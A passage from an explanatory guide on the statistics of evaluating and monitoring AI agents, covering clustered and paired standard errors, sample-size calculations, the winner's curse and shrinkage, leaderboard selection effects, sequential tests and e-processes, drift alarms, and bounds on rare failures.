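In five of the six rows, two runs per question give almost the same result as 64. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, which has only 26 questions. GPT-4o nearly always failed most of them. To get a single overall measure of consistency, a client would do better to run many tasks a few times each than a few tasks 32 times.

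Measuring an agent's reliability on one particular task takes many runs. If the agent's true probability of success is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points after eight runs and 6 points after 64. A company that plans to let an agent issue the same kind of refund thousands of times may find the 64 runs worth paying for.

### Tasks that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that the client draws every task independently, which is untrue of support tickets about the same faulty product. Miller adapted a standard remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. It adds to the usual variance a term for each pair of tasks in the same group:

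(clustered standard error)² = (usual standard error)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks from one group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If the agent tends to succeed on all the tasks in a group or fail on all of them, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller compared clustered standard errors with the usual ones for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

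When all groups have the same size m, and two results from one group have correlation r, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. For 100 tickets, ten about each of ten products, a correlation of 0.3 gives a factor of 3.7, so the tickets carry as much information as 27 independent ones. Repeated runs of one task also form a group, and their correlation is the ICC. This is why, in Astra's case, 100 runs on 20 tasks gave only as much information as single runs of 29 separate tasks.

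In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few tasks, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size. When there are enough groups, a simpler method is to resample whole groups at random many times and see how much the average changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this with 30 questions that each have six paraphrases, treating the 180 prompts as 30 independent units.

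### Testing two agents on the same tasks

Task difficulty adds noise to a single agent's score, but much of it cancels when two agents attempt the same tasks. If a task is hard for both, it lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each task. The variance of that difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

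where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the agents tend to succeed at the same tasks. Comparing only the two averages leaves out the last term.

Suppose the old agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and a new one succeeds at 88 of the same tasks. If the client treats the two results as separate samples, the difference of 8 points has a standard error of 5.2 points, so chance could easily explain it. Now suppose the client compares the results task by task and finds that both agents succeeded at 78 tasks, both failed at 10, only the new agent succeeded at 10, and only the old agent succeeded at 2. The paired standard error is 3.4 points, so the difference is more than twice the standard error.

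McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for this purpose, uses only the 12 tasks on which the agents disagreed. If the two agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to two would then be 3.9%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free library that performs the test, along with Wilson intervals, resampling by group and sample-size calculations.

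Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, it would be about 1.4 times as large, so pairing gives the same precision with roughly half the tasks. This result comes from models with similar scores on tests with right and wrong answers. Wang did not adjust for related questions, so a client whose tasks come in groups still needs clustered standard errors.

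Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. It cancels much of the difference in difficulty between tasks but none of the variation between runs, which Wang found was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to separate them. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and combining it with many runs per problem lowered it to between 2 and 4. The same runs would be more useful on new tasks, but HumanEval has only those 164 problems.

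### Errors that more tasks do not remove

A client can calculate every standard error correctly and still be too confident, because the grader and the instructions also affect the score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the choice of grading model and the wording of prompts add to the uncertainty. Kaplan cites this work as showing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which matches an earlier version of the abstract. The current version gives 53 to 70%, so the corrected standard errors are about two to three times as large as the usual ones.

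"Typical" is also too broad, because the current figure comes from only two applications, one on the safety of chatbot answers and one on political ideology. In the safety application, three models graded 141 answers from four chatbots. Differences in the graders' overall strictness made up 44% of the variance in the average score, and another 17% came from graders disagreeing about particular answers. Many of the borderline cases required judging whether a refusal was adequate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a grading model, the wording of the prompt contributed less than 3% of the variance, and the usual 95% intervals did only slightly worse than they should.

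A client has little reason to triple its error bars if its agent writes code that passes or fails a fixed test. It does have reason to if a model grades its customer letters and it wants to know how good the letters are, not just how that model scores them. Sending more letters won't help, because the same model grades them all. Messing simulated this with three models that compared pairs of chatbot answers under five prompt wordings. The usual 95% intervals, calculated from one grader and one wording, contained the average over all graders and wordings reasonably often with 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around one grader's scores. Averaging over several grading models reduced the error more than any other single change.

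The harness can have a similar effect on agents. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs by 17 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals, which count only the variation between repeated runs, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness separated none of them. This added uncertainty matters to a client that reads the leaderboard and then uses another harness. When a client tests the agents in the harness it will use, that harness's effect is part of what it wants to measure.

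### How many tasks a comparison needs

Before testing two agents, a client can calculate how many tasks would be enough. It has to accept two risks: finding a difference when there is none, usually 5%, and missing a real difference, usually 20%. To limit the first, it treats a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To limit the second, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in total. If the agents have true success rates p and q and each attempts n separate tasks, this gives

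n = 2.8² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

For 80% against 90%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so each agent needs about 200 tasks. For 90% against 92%, the bracket falls to 0.164, but the squared difference falls to 0.0004, so each agent needs about 3,200. Halving the difference the client wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

If both agents attempt the same tasks, the variance of the paired difference replaces the bracketed term and, by Wang's rule, is about half as large. It is smallest when the better agent succeeds at every task the other does, plus some more.

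| True success rates | Separate tasks, per agent | Same tasks, by Wang's rule | Same tasks, lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 100 | 70 |
| 90% and 92% | 3,200 | 1,600 | 380 |

Run-to-run variation keeps real agents above the lowest numbers, because even the better agent will sometimes fail a task that the other happens to complete. Repeats bring them closer. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, raising the number of runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7. (Miller prints 7.5 for the second figure, after a slip that puts the variance of the paired difference at 1/9 when the stated assumptions give 1/12.)

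The calculation assumes that the client chooses the number of tasks in advance. A client who checks the score after every task and stops as soon as one agent leads will find false differences more than 5% of the time.

### What a client with 30 tasks can say

Many clients will never have 200 suitable tasks, let alone 3,200. Suppose a client has 30 independent tasks and runs the agent once on each. If the agent succeeds at 24, the Wilson interval runs from 63% to 91%. The client can rule out that the agent fails half the time, but not that it fails a third of the time. With 27 successes, the interval is 74% to 97%. With 30, it is 89% to 100%, so even a perfect record is compatible with an agent that fails one task in ten.

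Thirty tasks are too few to tell a good agent from a very good one. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will succeed at 27 or more about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% will succeed at 24 or fewer about 7% of the time. If the client initially considered the two rates equally likely, 27 successes should make it about 75% sure of the higher one. That may be enough to choose between two agents with the same price, where a mistake would do little harm, but it is weak support for removing human checks.

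If two agents attempt the same 30 tasks, the client should count the tasks on which only one succeeded. If there are five such tasks and the same agent succeeded on all of them, the result just misses the usual 5% significance threshold under McNemar's test, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. Six out of six meets the threshold, as does eight out of nine. The test will reliably detect a difference in success rate of roughly 20 percentage points, which a faulty update might cause, but will usually miss a difference of 5 points.

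Running all 30 tasks five times would improve the estimate of the agent's quality only slightly. With Astra's variances, the standard error would fall from 8.8 points to 7.4, and no number of runs could bring it below 7.0. The client would learn much more about the 30 tasks themselves. The standard error of their average success rate would be 2.4 points, and the client would see which tasks the agent completes every time and which only sometimes. This is the information the client needs if those 30 tasks are the whole job.

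## How can a client compare many agents without picking the luckiest?

Suppose a client tries 20 agents on 50 tasks each and hires the one with the highest score. Even if all 20 have a true success rate of 60%, the winner should score about 73%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. About 13 points of the winner's score are therefore luck. On its next 50 tasks it should succeed about 60% of the time, and the client may think it has got worse.

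Each of the 20 scores is a fair estimate on its own, but picking the highest introduces error because the agent with that score has probably had good luck. Statisticians call this error the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates. The best of five such agents should score about 68%, and the best of 100 about 77%. If the agents attempt the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 should score about 69%.

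### Pulling scores towards the average

When the agents do differ, the top scorer is probably better than average, but by less than its score suggests. Shrinkage allows for this by moving every score part of the way towards the group average:

estimate = group average + w × (score − group average)

w = true variance among agents / (true variance + sampling variance)

The true variance measures how much the agents' qualities differ, and the sampling variance is the square of the standard error. If the qualities have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true variance is 25. The sampling variance is 48, so w is 25/(25 + 48), or 0.34, and an observed score of 73% gives an estimate of about 64%. With 500 tasks per agent, the sampling variance would be only 4.8, and the estimate would be 71%.

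A client can estimate the variance in the agents' true success rates by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the observed scores. If 20 agents' scores have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, their variance is about 73, and subtracting a sampling variance of 48 leaves 25 for real differences. With so few agents, that estimate has a standard error of about 24, so the client should check whether its choice would change under other plausible values of the true variance.

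The best-known demonstration comes from baseball. In the 1970s, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages towards the group's average of 26.5% cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds.

Shrinkage can still mislead about an exceptional individual. Roberto Clemente, one of the best hitters of his time, had an early batting average of 40%, which shrinkage reduced to 29.4%. He hit 34.6% over the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was about as far off as the raw one. An agent in the group of 20 with a true quality of 80% would get an estimate of only about 67% on average. Running more tasks would correct this, because w rises as the sampling variance falls.

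An agent's estimated success rate also depends on the comparison group. Suppose 19 of the agents use last year's models and one uses a new model whose other users report success rates around 75%. If the new agent scores 73%, shrinking that score towards the old agents' average gives 64%, while shrinking it towards the rates reported for the new model gives about 74%. The client should choose the group before seeing the scores, or it can pick whichever group gives its preferred agent the best estimate.

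### Separating skill from luck in a whole population

Before choosing an agent, a client may want to know whether any of them is really better than the others. Investors have the same problem with mutual funds, because some of the thousands of managers who pick stocks will do well by chance. Researchers measure a fund's success by its alpha, its average return above that of a comparable portfolio that follows the market.

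Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, simulated a world in which every true alpha is zero. They took the monthly returns of 3,156 US funds from 1984 to 2006 and subtracted each fund's estimated alpha. They then drew months at random, using the same months for all funds, and estimated the alphas again. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how widely alphas would spread through luck alone.

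The real funds did worse than the simulated ones, in which every manager has just enough skill to cover costs. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year after costs, which would make any manager look skilled. Yet about 90% of the simulations produced a better result at that percentile, and only the top 3% of funds did about as well as in the simulations. Fama and French conclude that some managers probably have more than enough skill to cover costs, but that investors cannot tell them from bad managers who were lucky. With fees added back, the best funds beat the simulations, so there was some skill, but fees took most of the benefit.

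If all the agents attempted the same tasks, a client can simulate how they would score if they were equally skilled. For each task, the client keeps the number of successes but assigns them at random among the agents, then recalculates every agent's score. After repeating this a few thousand times, it can compare the real winner's score with the best score from each shuffle. If the real score is no higher than a typical best score from the shuffles, the client has no good evidence that the winner is better than the rest.

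*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimated how many funds that looked skilled were just lucky. Each fund was given a p-value, the probability that a fund with zero alpha would have a result at least as extreme. The p-values of funds whose true alpha is zero are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of funds whose true alpha is positive or negative are mostly close to 0. Nearly all p-values above 0.6 therefore belong to zero-alpha funds.

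In the study's worked example, 30% of all funds have a p-value above 0.6. Zero-alpha funds should fall in that range 40% of the time, so they make up 0.30/0.40, or 75%, of all funds. In a test at the 10% level, 5% of zero-alpha funds will look significantly good by luck, which is 3.75% of all funds. In total, 5.6% of all funds look significantly good, so about two-thirds of those are lucky. Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 real funds from 1975 to 2006 and estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha after costs, 24.0% were unskilled and 0.6% were skilled, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero.

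Later work suggests that both methods can miss real skill. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% and found that the false-discovery method misclassified 65% of them as zero-alpha. Barras and colleagues replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020) that the bias was much smaller under other reasonable assumptions and with data up to 2018. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that the Fama–French simulation sometimes gave funds with short histories even fewer months of data than they really had. This produced extreme results by chance, which made real skill harder to detect. After correcting the flaw, Harvey and Liu found stronger evidence of skill than Fama and French had, though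 weaker than in a rival study.

When records are short, finding no skilled agents is weak evidence that there are none. The false-discovery method also needs a large population. With 2,076 funds, the estimated share of zero-alpha funds has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but with 20 agents the standard error would be about 26 points.

### Agents tried on different tasks

If a client sends most of its hard tasks to agent C and most of its easy ones to agent D, C may score lower than D even if C is the better agent.

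| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| D | 32 of 40 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

C did better on both kinds of task but has the lower total. The simplest correction is to apply each agent's two success rates to the same mix of tasks. If half the client's tasks are easy and half are hard, C should succeed at 75% of them and D at 60%.

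Logistic regression makes the same correction when there are more agents and more kinds of task. It works with the odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

log odds of success = ability of the agent − difficulty of the task

In this example, C's odds of success are 9 to 1 on easy tasks and 1.5 to 1 on hard ones, while D's are 4 to 1 and 0.67 to 1. C's odds are 2.25 times D's in both cases, so the regression estimates C's ability as 0.81 higher than D's (the natural logarithm of 2.25). Adjusting for difficulty corrects for the unfair assignment of tasks, but the difference has a standard error of 0.61, so it could still be due to chance.

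An item-response model estimates each task's difficulty from how all the agents did on it. The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the equation above and comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. The agents' tasks must overlap to some extent. If C had received only hard tasks and D only easy ones, the client could not tell from the results whether D was more able or just had easier work. The client should also avoid labelling a task "hard" because an agent failed it, since that would excuse the failure.

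If all agents attempt the same tasks, the Rasch model gives the same ability estimate to agents that solve the same number, whichever tasks they solve. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that which tasks an agent solves can still be informative. In its example, one model answers only a question that 90% of models can answer, while another answers only a question that 20% can. A client who considers these two models equal ignores what other models' results show about how hard the questions are.

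### What Bayesian ranking adds

Xiao and colleagues at Tencent use those other results as prior knowledge. They ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions and ranked the models by success rate. When a new model answers the same questions, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible position in the ranking. With 20 questions, the method gave one position a probability of at least 65% for each of five new models. With ten or fewer, the probability of the most likely position fell below 50%.

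The method separated two models that had the same 65% accuracy on 20 questions. However, nobody knew the new models' true ranks, so the experiment measured the method's confidence in its rankings but not how often they were right. Xiao and colleagues also picked questions that strong and weak models answered differently, so a client's ordinary tasks may separate agents less well.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of ranking 11 models on four mathematics competitions. Its Bayesian method gives each question a uniform prior and updates it after every run. The paper counted how many runs per question were needed before the ranking matched the 80-run ranking and stopped changing. On one competition, this took about 27 runs with the Bayesian method and 49 with pass@k. On another, it took 44 with the Bayesian method and 70 with pass@k.

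Most of this advantage comes from dropping pass@k. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with the uniform prior, the method always ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy. It therefore can't stop a client from choosing the luckiest agent. It also shrinks every score towards 50% rather than towards the group average. With one run per task, an observed 73% becomes 58%, even if similar agents average 70%.

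A more useful rule for a client is to declare no winner when two agents' intervals overlap. For two equally wide 95% intervals, the rule requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. That is too strict for comparing two agents, but it suits comparisons among many. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so if all were equally good, the usual 5% test would produce about ten false differences and the stricter rule about one.

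### Why leaderboard winners look better than they are

The top score on a public leaderboard tends to be too high, even if every developer is honest, because it is the highest of many scores that vary by chance. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the leader's excess among 173 entries on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, re-ranked the entries, and measured how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After averaging over 5,000 draws and scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the two joint leaders' 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.

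That is far less than the 13 points in the opening example, because there are ten times as many tasks and all the entries share them. But the leaders' margins are small too. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group that the data cannot reliably separate. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

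Developers can also select for luck by testing many versions in private and publishing the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies could privately test several variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and withhold the results they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their luck was independent, the highest score should be about two standard errors too high.

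Choosing the best variant can also improve the product, because the variants may really differ. But the published score will still overstate the improvement. Singh and colleagues also note that nothing guaranteed that customers could use the version on the leaderboard. They recommend permanently publishing every submitted variant's score and limiting private tests, for example to three variants at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, which had a stake in the rules because its own models were on the leaderboard.

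An outsider rarely knows how many variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden attempts a developer could have made without undermining a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, since 27 identical models would have no more chance of a lucky score than one. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones.

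Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the model just below it. Even without any hidden variants, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. Neighbours in a crowded ranking are the hardest pairs to separate, so a client can still reasonably use the leaderboard to draw up a shortlist, but shouldn't choose the first agent over the second because it ranks higher.

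### Dropping weak candidates and confirming the winner

Testing 20 agents on 50 tasks each takes 1,000 runs, many of them on agents that are clearly not good enough. The client can spend the same budget in steps:

1. Run all 20 agents on 20 tasks and keep the best ten (400 runs).
2. Run those ten on 20 more tasks and keep the five with the best combined scores (200 runs).
3. Run those five on another 40 tasks and choose the leader over all 80 (200 runs).
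4. Run the leader on 200 fresh tasks (200 runs).

The main danger is dropping the best agent early. Suppose one agent has a true quality of 75% and the other 19 have 60%. If their results are independent, the best agent has about an 8% chance of missing the top ten when the first step has 20 tasks, and about a 16% chance when it has ten. When several agents are close to the cut-off, keeping them all for another step is safer.

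The client needs fresh tasks because each surviving agent's earlier score partly reflects the luck that helped it survive. The client should estimate the winner's quality from the last 200 tasks alone, which give a standard error of about 3 points. If it already uses another agent, it should run that agent on the same 200 tasks for a fair comparison. If the winner disappoints and the client tries the runner-up and then the next agent on those tasks, it is selecting by luck again and needs new tasks.

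This plan takes 280 different tasks, more than many clients have. A client with fewer can choose the winner on half of its tasks and score it on the other half. Xu and colleagues did this 200 times on each of their benchmarks and found that the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.4 points. Their correction, calculated from the first half alone, reduced the error to 0.7 points. A client that can't spare half its tasks can therefore choose the winner using all of them, then apply shrinkage or a similar correction to its score.

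## What can a running record prove about an agent in use?

Each task an agent finishes for a client adds a result to its record. Suppose the agent handles 20 tasks a day, and the client wants to stop checking its work when the record shows a success rate above 80%. Every evening the client calculates a 95% interval from all the results so far, and stops checking the work on the first evening when the whole interval lies above 80%.

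An ordinary 95% interval can't support this plan, because its 95% holds only if the client fixes the number of tasks in advance and looks once. If the true rate is exactly 80%, one look gives a misleading interval about 5% of the time, and every further look adds another chance of error. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 14%. With 20 looks it is about 25%, and roughly half of those errors favour the agent. A client who keeps looking will eventually be misled. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that continuous checking of a p-value is certain to end in a false rejection. The client stops during a lucky run, before later results can bring the agent's observed rate back down.

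### A test that allows a look after every task

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that lets the client look after every result. The client chooses two success rates to tell apart, here 80% and 90%, and accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. It then keeps a score:

1. Start at zero.
2. After each success, add ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118.
3. After each failure, add ln(0.1/0.2), which means subtracting 0.693.
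4. Stop and choose 90% if the score reaches +2.94, stop and choose 80% if it reaches −2.94, and otherwise continue.

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record would be for an agent with a 90% success rate and for one with an 80% success rate. The limit of 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05), or ln(19), so the client stops when the record is 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other.

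Twenty-five straight successes are just enough to reach the upper limit. One failure cancels about six successes, because an 80% agent fails twice as often as a 90% agent, while a 90% agent succeeds only an eighth more often. After two failures, the client would need 37 successes in total to reach the limit. Five failures in a row at the start would end the test in favor of 80%.

Checking the record often does not invalidate this test. Any series of results that ends at the upper limit, long or short, is at least 19 times as probable for a 90% agent as for an 80% agent. The total probability of reaching the limit is therefore also at least 19 times as high for the 90% agent. Since a 90% agent can't reach the limit more than 100% of the time, an 80% agent can reach it at most 1/19 of the time, or 5.3%.

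The test also saves tasks, averaging roughly 75 if the true rate is 90% and 65 if it is 80%, while a test with the same error rates and a fixed number of tasks needs about 133. The average is highest, at more than 100 tasks, when the true rate is near 85.5%, where the gains and losses balance. A single test can take much longer.

Reaching the upper limit is good evidence against a rate of 80% or less, but it doesn't prove that the rate is 90%, because an agent with a true rate of 86% would also reach the limit more often than not.

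### Evidence that stays valid whenever the client stops

Clients often stop for reasons that Wald's rule doesn't allow for, such as a spent budget or a manager who wants an answer today. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the client stops. It works like a series of bets with imaginary money. The client starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the agent succeeds at most 80% of the time. After each task,

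new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − 0.8))

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The client chooses the size of the bet, λ, before it sees the result. It can be anything from 0 to 1.25, the point at which one failure would take all the money. If the agent's success probability is p, the multiplier averages 1 + λ(p − 0.8), which is never above 1 when the claim is true. No choice of bets or stopping time can then give the client an average profit.

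By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the probability that the client's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, take α = 0.05, and suppose the client's wealth reached 20 more than one time in 20 and the client always stopped playing there. Its average final wealth would exceed its starting wealth of 1, which is impossible in a game with no average profit. A client who tests the claim by rejecting it only when the client's wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false rejection, however often the client checks the record.

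With λ = 0.625, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it. These are the ratios in Wald's test, so that test is one way of betting. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes 26 straight successes instead of 25. With the e-process, the client can also change the size of its bets as it learns, or pause and resume next month. The client can use a negative λ to bet that the agent succeeds less than 80% of the time.

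The client can bet separately against every possible success rate and keep the rates against which its wealth has never reached 20. These rates form an interval that is valid at all times, but at any one moment it is wider than an interval designed for a single look. The single-look interval is better for a client who will look only once.

### Sequential tests on AI systems

An average success rate can hide a kind of task on which an agent does badly, such as invoices in a foreign currency. An auditor who searches for such a weakness usually chooses each new case in light of earlier results, which ordinary tests don't allow. Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to make this search statistically sound. Their auditor bets against the claim that the system meets a minimum success rate on every group of cases that makes up at least a given share of its work.

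For example, suppose the minimum is 80% and the auditor suspects that the rate on foreign invoices is 50%. Each failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each success by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Six failures in ten cases would raise it to 37, enough to reject the claim. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the method kept false rejections within its limit and sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. Because the auditor picks cases that look hard, the success rate on those cases is not a reliable estimate of the average.

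Showing that no weakness exists is harder. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second bet, against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find one. Winning this bet shows only that the auditor's search failed. They prove that, with a large enough budget, the result extends to the whole system if the strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists.

A sequential test can also run inside one task, to stop an attempt that is going wrong. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from a verifier, a model that scores each step of a run. After every step, their method estimates how much more typical the scores are of failing runs than of successful ones:

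ratio = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Here g is the estimated probability that this run will succeed, given its scores so far, and π is the share of all runs that succeed. If 60% of runs succeed but the estimate for this one has fallen to 20%, the ratio is 4 × 1.5, or 6. The method stops the run when the ratio crosses a limit.

Because g is an estimate, Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the error rate. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the limit from past runs, using the highest ratio that each successful run reached. A client who wants 95% confidence that the method will stop no more than 5% of successful runs needs at least 59 successful runs to set the limit. This guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones.

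In tests on six datasets with three agents, E-valuator controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than simpler uses of the same verifier scores. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, a trade-off many clients would refuse.

Sequential methods can also reduce the number of trials needed to test an agent before use. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped narrowing. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the score at the stopping point differed from the full-run score by at most 2.2 percentage points.

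Those savings may not carry over to agents, because the trials used exam questions and writing tasks. The average saving was also smaller for pass-or-fail results (73%) than for scores on a continuous scale (95%). The software has an extra safeguard against missing rare successes when the measured success rate is below 1%. A client who relies on a very good agent is worried about rare failures instead, and would have to measure the failure rate rather than the success rate to get the same protection.

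Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many tasks on a fixed list an agent completes with a probability above some threshold, such as 95%. Their method uses earlier results to keep a separate Beta distribution for each task, then reruns the task whose next result should reduce the uncertainty most. On 15 simulated household tasks and 27 web research questions, it needed 43 to 44% fewer runs than repeating every task equally often. It gave little advantage on a set of harmful requests that the model treated almost all alike, because no request needed more runs than the others.

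### When the agent changes

A record is useful only while the agent and its work stay roughly the same. Suppose an agent has succeeded at 180 of 200 tasks when its provider switches to a model that succeeds only 70% of the time. If the agent then succeeds at 21 of the next 30 tasks, its overall success rate is still 87%, because most of the recorded tasks came before the switch.

A cumulative-sum alarm, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, prevents a long run of successes from offsetting later failures. To detect a fall from 90% to 70%, the client can add 4 points for each failure and subtract 1 for each success, but never let the total go below zero. These points are in roughly the same ratio as the weights from Wald's method, 1.10 and 0.25. After a long run of successes, the total is at zero, so a few failures close together can quickly raise the alarm.

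The alarm threshold determines how often false alarms occur and how long a real decline goes unnoticed. The averages below are for independent tasks and a total that starts at zero.

| Alarm level | Tasks until a false alarm, if the rate stays at 90% | Tasks until the alarm, after a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81 | 11 |
| 12 | 350 | 19 |
| 16 | 1,250 | 27 |
| 20 | 4,300 | 34 |

At 20 tasks a day, an alarm level of 16 gives a false alarm about every two months and detects the fall in a day or two. A higher level is worthwhile if investigating an alarm is expensive, and a lower one is worthwhile if failures are expensive. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and at level 16 a fall to 80% takes an average of 77 tasks.

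The alarm doesn't show why the success rate fell. The provider may have changed the model or given it less computing power, or customers may have started sending harder requests. A client can check by keeping a fixed set of old tasks and rerunning them after an alarm. If the agent does as well on them as before, the new work is probably harder.

When a provider announces an update, the client can start a new record without waiting for an alarm and use the old record as a weak prior. For example, it can count 180 successes in 200 tasks as 18 in 20. The old results then help at first, but the client's results from the new version soon outweigh them.

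### Failures too rare to have happened yet

An agent with a perfect record may still have a failure rate that the client can't accept. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. After 100 runs without a failure, the client can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

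It takes 299 clean runs to show that an agent is at least 99% reliable, and 2,995 to show 99.9%. If one run fails, it takes 473 runs to show 99%. Even an agent with a true reliability of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

A client can check the results as often as it likes during this test, because an e-process also requires 299 successes in a row. If the client bets all its wealth on each run succeeding, against the claim that reliability is at most 99%, every success multiplies that wealth by 1/0.99. Starting from 1, the wealth passes 20 after 299 successes, but one failure at any point reduces it to zero. Smaller bets would survive a failure but need more runs.

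The client needs to know what an agent's failures cost as well as how often they happen, because some cost far more than others. Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks contain a formatting error that costs $10 to correct, and one in 1,000 sends a customer's records to the wrong person, at a cost of $5,000. The formatting errors cost an average of 50 cents per task, and the misdirected records cost $5. A single success rate would reflect the formatting errors almost entirely, even though the misdirected records cost ten times as much overall.

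The client should therefore count severe failures separately and calculate a separate upper bound for their rate. An agent that misdirects records once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of completing 299 tasks without misdirecting any. Even after 299 clean runs, the upper bound is still 1%. At $5,000 per failure, that allows for an average loss of $50 per task. If the client can't afford that risk, it needs a person or a fixed rule to check each message before it is sent, because 2,995 clean runs may take years.

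### Copies of one model fail together

A client can collect 300 runs quickly by starting ten copies of one model on each of 30 tasks. The copies share the same training, so when one fails a task, the others often will too. The client needs the same correction as for support tickets about one product. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent runs. If all of them succeed, the 3/n rule gives a rough upper bound of 5.5% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent runs.

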